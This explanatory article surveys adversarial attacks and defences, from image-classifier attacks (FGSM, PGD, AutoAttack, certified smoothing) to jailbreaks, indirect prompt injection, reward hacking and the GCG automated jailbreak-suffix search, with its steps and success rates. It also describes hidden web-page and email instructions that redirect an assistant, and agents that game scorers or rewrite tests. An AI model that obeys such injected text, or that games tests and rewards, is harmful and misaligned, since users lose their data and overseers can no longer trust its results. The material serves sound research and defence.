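# Adversarial attacks and defences for language models and multimodal agents

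## What adversarial attacks and proxy gaming are

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model misbehave by giving it an input designed for that purpose, such as a photograph altered so that an image classifier mislabels it. Proxy gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, occurs when a system gets a high score on a measure while failing at what the measure stands for, and it requires no attacker. For example, a system playing a boat-racing game might circle forever collecting bonus points and never finish the race.

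*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces research on adversarial attacks back to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute inputs that fool neural networks, and a large literature on attacking image classifiers followed. The targets now include chatbots, vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) and agents (models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line).

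### An attack as a search

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient measures, for each number that the loss depends on, how quickly the loss rises or falls as that number increases slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters step by step until the loss on the training examples is low.

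An attacker can run the same machinery the other way. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write the attack as an optimisation problem in which the parameters θ stay fixed and the input moves uphill:

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the original input, y is the right answer and δ is the change the attacker makes. The perturbation set Δ contains all the changes the rules allow. For images, the usual rule is that the attacker can shift each pixel by at most a small amount ε, often 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. If the model answers wrongly on x + δ, that input is an adversarial example. In the notes' example, adding noise too faint for a person to see makes the classifier label a picture of a pig as an airliner.

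A linear model shows how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker can raise or lower each input by 0.03. Raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering the others shifts the output by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the output by about 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but one hypothesis is that they are nearly linear over short distances. The experiments that Mądry and colleagues review are consistent with this, since random noise seldom fools a classifier, while noise in a computed direction often does.

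Mądry and colleagues think adversarial examples are unsurprising, because standard training minimises the average loss on ordinary examples and its objective doesn't account for an adversary. In their view, adversarial examples reveal a gap between what developers optimise a model to do and what they assume it will also learn. Adversarial training tries to close this gap by running the attacker's search inside the training loop.

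### What a threat model states

Calling a model robust means very little without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by describing the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into disrupting a service, forcing wrong outputs and extracting private information. For generative models they add a fourth, enabling misuse, in which someone tries to get past the owner's restrictions on the system.

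An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the weights and gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send queries and see outputs. Many real cases fall in between. An attacker without a closed model's weights can build an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. If it works there, the attack is said to transfer. Knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested, whereas a static attack set is a fixed list of old attacks that testers reuse on each new defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of publishing defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

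An attacker might be able to change a few pixels, a prompt, a web page that the model will later read, part of the training data, or the model's weights. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) points out that someone who has the weights doesn't need specially crafted inputs, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Researchers have tended to neglect how much computation attacks require. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack reaches its goal, at a fixed number of tries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk Under Pressure* that this treats all tries as if they required equal computation. When ten tries are allowed, a model that complies on the first and one that complies only on the tenth both score 100%. They therefore counted the arithmetic operations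 each attack uses, including those for generating and judging answers, and measured how many an attack needs per request before it has succeeded on half of a benchmark's 200 harmful requests.

On Qwen2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, three attacks compared as follows.

| Attack | Share of requests broken within ten steps | Trillions of operations per request to break half |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates, picked at random | 94% | 23 |
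| A second model rewrites the prompt after each failure | 97% | 39 |
| Search guided by the model's gradients | 73% | 400 |

The rewriting attack has the highest success rate, but the templates reach 50% success with fewer operations. How robust a model appears also depends on the attack. Going from the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 to the 7B version multiplied the operations needed by about 20 for the gradient-guided search, but by less than three for the templates. Counting operations leaves out the hours spent inventing the templates, so it is an incomplete measure of effort, but it allows very different attacks to be compared on one scale.

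### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack in which a user gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a company has trained an AI maths tutor for children never to swear. A pupil gets around this rule by asking for a short play about a pirate who stubs his toe, and the tutor swears in the pirate's lines.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, a cook asks a browsing assistant to compare three pancake recipes. The owner of one site has hidden a line in the page instructing any AI model that reads it to rank that recipe first, and the assistant does so. The site owner had no authority to give this instruction, and neither the cook nor the developer wanted it followed. The same mechanism does more damage in an email program. Vassilev and colleagues describe a message that causes an assistant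 that reads it to forward the user's private mail to the attacker.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote a post to distinguish them after repeatedly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The distinction matters because the defences differ. The tutor's swearing is against the rules whoever asks for it, so a filter can look for swearing. Ranking a recipe first or forwarding an email is acceptable if the user asked for it, so a filter that looks only at content will miss the attack. The defender has to establish where the instruction came from.

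That is hard because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page all reach a language model as a single sequence of tokens, the chunks of text (a word or a piece of one) that a model reads and writes. Nothing in the format reliably marks some tokens as commands and others as data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that someone typed into a form.

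### Why text differs from images

Gradient search for adversarial inputs is harder in text than in images. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly and follow the gradient in tiny steps. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient gives only a rough hint about which swaps will help. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues judged that people working by hand still found worse failures in language models than automated search did, the reverse of the situation for image classifiers. If a language model also accepts images, the attacker can again follow the gradient in small steps by changing pixels.

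A second difficulty is measuring how much an attack changes the input. If each pixel in a picture of a pig changes by at most 8/255, the picture still shows a pig, so a new label must be the model's mistake. In text, the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* also observes that nobody inspects prompts before a model reads them, so an attacker gains little by keeping changes invisible. Most work on jailbreaks therefore sets no limit on the input, which is more realistic but leaves researchers without a common standard for comparing defences.

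Then there is the question of what counts as success. A classifier's label is right or wrong. "Harmful output" has no exact test, and most researchers hand the decision to another language model that acts as judge. Rando and colleagues list what can go wrong:

- Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is useless.
- An attack that fools the model may fool the judge as well, and so go down as a failure.
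- A defence that uses the same judge as its own filter will pass every test by construction.

Prompt injection is somewhat easier to score, since a tester can check whether the agent took the injected action, such as sending an email. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers. They argue that a classifier must still label a picture of guacamole correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, which makes it hard to define what the chatbot must never explain and harder to check that it never does.

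### Proxy gaming

A fallible judge is an example of a proxy: a measure that stands in for something people care about and cannot measure directly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Take a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ such that

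J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is not hackable, though this is not obvious.

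Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. There can be other exceptions when only a finite set of policies is considered. The definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if any switch between policies would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if training is unlikely to find that switch.

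For language models, the proxy is often a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model can then score any answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. At first the score and the real quality tend to rise together, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward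 model's training data, where the score is least reliable. The survey's examples of proxy gaming include padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning, and agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

### One kind of search, three questions

Reinforcement learning against a scorer has the same structure as an attack on it. An attacker varies an input until a fixed model makes a large error, while a policy varies its answers, which are the scorer's inputs, until the score is high. Scoring errors in the policy's favour are one way to reach a high score. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy resembles a perturbation set, since both limit how far the search may go. Some researchers deliberately use reinforcement learning as an attack. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find answers that a reward model overrates, and in *Fooling Reward Models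 with Gibberish* (2026) such training raised the share of nonsense answers that outscored GPT-5's from about 1% to 100%. Ordinary training can also exploit a scorer's errors without anyone intending an attack, as in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), where scores became nearly perfect while accuracy did not change.

The likeness makes it tempting to treat robustness as one property. It is safer to ask three questions:

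- Does a scorer withstand optimisation, so that a higher score still means a better answer?
- Does an agent withstand hostile input, such as a jailbreak or an injected instruction?
- Does an agent cheat when nobody attacks it?

Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an attacker from their taxonomy, so a system could pass every test in it and still cheat. There is some reason to expect better scorers to reduce cheating, because an agent whose training never rewarded a faked result has less opportunity to learn faking. There is less reason to expect this of better defences against hostile input. An agent trained to ignore every instruction that does not come from its user may still edit the tests when its user asks it to make them pass.

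## Image classifiers: a decade of attacks and defences on CIFAR-10

Researchers used image classifiers to develop many of today's methods for attacking neural networks and testing defences. Much of this work used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per picture. Researchers train classifiers on 50,000 of the pictures and test them on the other 10,000.

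Researchers report two figures for each classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make, usually a shift of up to 8/255 in each of the image's 3,072 colour values. On RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

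### From one gradient step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It has four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values, leaving the weights alone.
3. Discard the size of each gradient entry and keep only its sign.
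4. Raise each pixel value by ε where the sign is positive and lower it by ε where the sign is negative.

As a formula:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient because the rule limits each pixel separately. Moving one pixel by the full allowance doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so if the loss is close to linear, the best attack moves every pixel as far as allowed.

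This is exactly right for a linear model, where the shifts add up as they did in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score w·x, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 8/255, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the model labels a picture "cat" whenever the score is above zero, the attacker can get that label for any picture scoring between −0.96 and zero.

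On CIFAR-10, the attack made one network mislabel 87% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged this explanation by testing its main assumption, that a picture and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region of the network. The two lay in different regions, and the network's output changed slope more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one.

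If the output bends along the way, one long step is a poor way to climb, and several short steps with a fresh gradient at each should do better. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed range, computes the gradient there and moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. Any value now more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, which is the "projection". Then the attacker repeats the process from the new point:

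xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here Π stands for the projection. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the attacker is descending on the negative of the loss.)

A PGD search might get stuck at a local maximum of the loss when a much higher one is nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested for this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points but reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If that is right, training against PGD makes sense, because a network that withstands it should withstand gradient attacks in general.

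### Why the attacks must be fresh

Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's search for the permitted change that most increases the loss, given the current weights θ. The outer part is the developer's search for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If that average were very small, it would amount to a guarantee, because the loss would be small for every permitted change, including those nobody has thought of.

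For each training batch, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures as if they were ordinary examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at the worst δ. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

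The attack has to run inside the training loop because the worst δ depends on the weights θ, so attacks computed before the weights change become outdated. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined a defence that generated strong attacks on one network in advance, added them to the training set of a second, and used only one-step attacks while training the second. At roughly half the usual perturbation limit, the second network kept about 16% accuracy under attack, while a network trained against fresh PGD attacks kept over 70%. The defence used both stale attacks and weak ones, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the gap.

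Generating new attacks throughout training does not make a network robust if the attacks are too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with one-step attacks on handwritten digits, and it cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate near 90%. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step attacks of the maximum allowed size, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

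Their own network trained against seven PGD steps and reached the following accuracies in 2017:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD built on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD built on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Testing with only the last attack would have made the problem look nearly solved. The experiments also showed that a network must be larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images accurately. When the researchers trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every picture to the same class.

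### How other defences failed

Adversarial training took a lot of compute and left more than half the test pictures open to attack, so researchers looked for alternatives. Some left the classifier unchanged and tried to detect adversarial examples before they reached it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such schemes from seven papers and broke all of them. They added the detector to the attacker's loss, so that the attack searched for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Many of the schemes failed even against an attacker who did not know which one was in use. The schemes relied on statistical traces that were specific to particular attacks, and an attacker could avoid leaving them.

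A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, all claimed to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven depended on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defences spoiled the gradient that the attacker uses to find adversarial examples, in one of three ways, but did not remove the examples themselves.

Some defences inserted a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the digits the same, so the gradient is zero. Attackers run the real defence forwards but replace that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Other defences added randomness, such as resizing and padding each picture by a random amount. Attackers average the gradient over many random draws. Still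 others passed the picture through a long repeated computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Attackers can approximate that computation or reformulate the problem to avoid it.

With these techniques Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The random-resizing defence's developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Thermometer encoding alone fell from 50% to zero. Its developers had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, worse than adversarial training without the encoding. This was probably because the network had been training against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

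The paper also lists symptoms of a spoiled gradient, and they are useful because they require no new attack:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger allowance does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one does not bring accuracy down to zero.

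Mądry and colleagues give an example of the last symptom. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.7 of its full range. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the attack in that paper must have missed changes that would have fooled the classifier.

Developers later tested their defences more often with their own adaptive attacks, but these tests could still miss weaknesses. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tramèr and colleagues examined recent defences in 2020 and broke many whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. An attack meant to be adaptive can fail because the developer stops it too early or aims it at the wrong part of the defence.

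### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples but no reliable way to rank the defences in them. AutoAttack, one of two tools that changed this, is a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second runs the same search with a loss that stays the same when a network scales its scores up or down. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. The fourth is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so it still works where the gradient is useless. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to change the label of, and a picture counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and colleagues measured lower robustness than the original paper reported for almost every defence they tested.

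RobustBench is a leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It fixes the dataset and the allowed perturbation size, and the organisers rerun each evaluation themselves. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. The organisers accepted that the rules might exclude a good idea, because they considered reliable results more important than accepting every kind of defence.

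AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can overfit to it. The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to the network that now ranks first. Under AutoAttack, this appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The robust accuracy of another entry, based on differential equations, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%.

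Even the lowest number in that column is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Checking exactly whether any exist is intractable for networks of useful size.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its best-known form in 2019, makes such proofs feasible for large networks by changing what the classifier does. To label a picture, the user makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Call the probability of that answer p, and suppose it is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a distance

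R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, or ℓ2: square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the root.

The proof uses the overlap between the noisy copies of a picture and the noisy copies of the attacked picture. If the attack is small compared with σ, the two distributions nearly coincide, so no network can give very different answers on average across them. The worst case is a network that separates its answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. For that network, an attack of length r lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

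Suppose σ is 0.25 and the most common answer has a probability p of 99%. Then R is about 0.58, and no attack of that length will change the answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee is much stronger than any result in an attack table, but it covers only the answer's stability, and a stable answer can be wrong. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, users state the guarantee with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, and each certified prediction can take thousands of runs of the network. A larger σ extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

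A certificate's radius also limits the straight-line length of a change, rather than the shift in each value. When an attacker moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, that length is 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 0.58 does not cover this change, and the largest equal shift it covers is below 3/255 per value.

RobustBench excludes classifiers with random components, so its ranking does not include smoothed classifiers. It does include one network with a different kind of certificate. AutoAttack shows that this network's robust accuracy is at most 32.64%, and the proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so the true value is known to within half a point. The tradeoff is a low clean accuracy of 44.73%.

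### Accuracy then and now

The RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10, with an allowance of 8/255, give this history:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | None |
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| Leader in 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Yes |
| Leader since 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic pictures |

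The current leader is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June. Robust accuracy rose by about 30 points in seven years, but the top entry has not changed since.

Much of the gain came from data and computation. Running a ten-step attack on every training picture makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. The 300 million synthetic pictures from an image generator are 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 has for training. Robust overfitting may be one reason so much data is needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on the test pictures peaks partway through training and then falls significantly as training continues. With more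 data, a network sees each picture fewer times and has less opportunity to memorise it.

Training methods that use less compute have also improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs tried collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is higher than the much larger 2017 network's accuracy, but a multi-step method using several times as much compute did better in the same comparison.

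Robustness also lowers clean accuracy, and papers seldom report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 rule, the robust models' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The standard network in the table is an old one that trained on no additional pictures, so the small gap between its 94.78% and the leader's 93.68% understates the loss.

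### What scaling predicts

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether size alone would finish the job. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula that researchers also use for language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer synthetic images raise E and the data term. The fit indicated that earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network less than a third the size of the previous leader, trained with the same amount of compute, beat it by about a point.

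In the longer forecast, robust accuracy levels off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The leading model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The projection spans nine orders of magnitude, so its details deserve little trust, and a better training method would change it. But it is fairly strong evidence that scaling up the methods of 2024 won't reach 90%.

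The ceiling at 90% may exist because some attacks change what a picture shows. The researchers took the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong and asked three people and GPT-4 to label them. By their criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer matched their labels. Some had become a blur, while others showed a recognisable animal of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people labelled all the remaining pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, the same as the predicted ceiling. The study is small, and the three people were all members of the research team, but it undermines the assumption behind the 8/255 rule that no permitted change alters what a picture shows. Without the 727 pictures, the leader scores 79.5%, still far below the score of about 96% for people.

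Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of that gap in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimate how many independent directions are covered by the set of all inputs that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. Real photographs of one class cover roughly 10 to 20 directions, while an ordinary network's "cat" set covers about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. A set that large fills almost the whole space, so every picture of a dog or a truck has a "cat" input very close by, and most inputs in the set look like noise to a person.

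Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets that lay further from a random starting point. Even the most robust network's sets extended in about 250 directions. For a few classes, changing random noise to raise a very robust network's score produced a recognisable horse or dog, which suggests that such networks make better objectives to optimise against. Salvatore and colleagues argue only that shrinking these sets is necessary for robustness. Their evidence is a correlation and a simplified mathematical model, which do not establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust.

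### Robustness to other changes

All these figures concern the ℓ∞ perturbation set, which limits the largest change to any single value. The other common choice, ℓ2, limits the straight-line length of the whole change, and RobustBench sets that limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Neither set contains the other. Moving one colour value by half its full range is allowed under the ℓ2 limit but not the ℓ∞ limit. However, the ℓ∞ limit allows a change of length 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 limit permits.

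Training against one kind of perturbation protects only partly against others. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against shifts smaller than those used in training, but accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply soon after shifts exceeded the training size. The digit network did resist fairly large ℓ2 changes. Athalye and colleagues, citing later tests, say that ℓ∞ training gives limited robustness under other distance measures. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework tried on ten RobustBench models, also reports worst-case failures under several distance measures that cannot be seen in a score based on only one.

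RobustBench separately ranks classifiers by their average accuracy on pictures with ordinary damage, such as blur or bad weather, that no attacker has chosen. The best score is 92.78%, and the top methods differ from those that lead the ℓ∞ table. The gains on CIFAR-10 do not carry over well to harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, the RobustBench leader has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%, which is about the level reached on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

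### What made progress measurable

The rise from 44% to 74% is narrow but believable, largely because of how the task is set up. Everyone defends against the same perturbation set, so nobody can improve a score by quietly choosing a weaker attacker. An error is a wrong label, which a program can count without a judge. Anyone who doubts a result can check it, because strong attacks take little compute.

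In most of computer security, the best attacks come from skilled people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that image classifiers were an exception, because simple algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Researchers expected the same tools to work on language models, but the automated attacks they built were slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune.

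## Automated search for jailbreak text: the greedy coordinate gradient attack

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, is the best known of these automated attacks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* against chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. It was the first widely used method for adapting gradient attacks from images to such models. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, found by a computer search. Much of the suffix is gibberish to people, but it makes the model far more likely to answer.

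### What the search optimises

An attacker could search for a suffix that makes one particular harmful answer likely. But a request usually has many possible answers, and the attacker doesn't know which of them is easiest to get from the model. Zou and colleagues therefore aimed only at the opening of the answer. If the request is for a guide to forging signatures, the target is "Sure, here is a guide to forging signatures". The loss is

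L(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

where r is the request, s is the suffix and t is the target opening. The probability p is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the opening in turn. Once an answer has started this way, the model will probably continue it, because refusals seldom follow such openings in the text it was trained on.

The target text repeats the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", the search could find a suffix that asks the model to ignore the request and tell a joke instead. The model would then answer "Sure" but produce nothing harmful.

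### The search loop

Each step of GCG works as follows:

1. Run the model on the request and the current suffix, and compute the gradient of the loss for every token that could stand at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and make 512 copies of the suffix, each with one token changed.
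4. Run the model on all 512 copies to find their actual losses.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from it.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token suffixes, so the search tests an extremely small fraction of them.

The gradient is only accurate enough to produce a shortlist, because it estimates the effect of small changes and swapping a token is a large one. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the loss at point x is x² − 2x, the current token is at 0, and two possible replacements are at 1 and 3. The slope at 0 is −2, so the gradient predicts that the token at 1 will lower the loss by 2 and the token at 3 will lower it by 6. The token at 1 actually lowers the loss by 1, and the token at 3 raises it by 3.

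HotFlip, a 2017 method for attacking text classifiers, made the swap with the best gradient. AutoPrompt, from 2020, tested several candidates by running the model, but only at one position chosen in advance. GCG considers all positions at once, which raised the success rate on the harder tasks with the same number of evaluations. When the goal was to make Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of strings and GCG on 88%. On Meta's Llama 2 7B, which had much more safety training, the figures were 3% and 57%.

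*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* estimates that GCG requires five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks, which is a serious obstacle to using it in adversarial training.

### One suffix for many requests and many models

A suffix is more useful to an attacker if it works on any request. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) had already noted, for earlier language systems, that someone with access to a model can compute a trigger once and give it to people who have no access. To build a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients over 25 harmful requests. They started with one request and added the next whenever the current suffix worked on all the requests so far. On 100 new requests, the resulting suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 84% on Llama 2 7B.

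The researchers then optimised suffixes on several open models together (Vicuna models and, in one case, also Guanaco) and tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
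| Asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets several tries, and the PaLM 2 column counts an attack as successful if any of eight answers was harmful. Transfer improved over roughly the first half of the search's 500 steps and then declined, apparently because the suffix was overfitting to the models it was built on.

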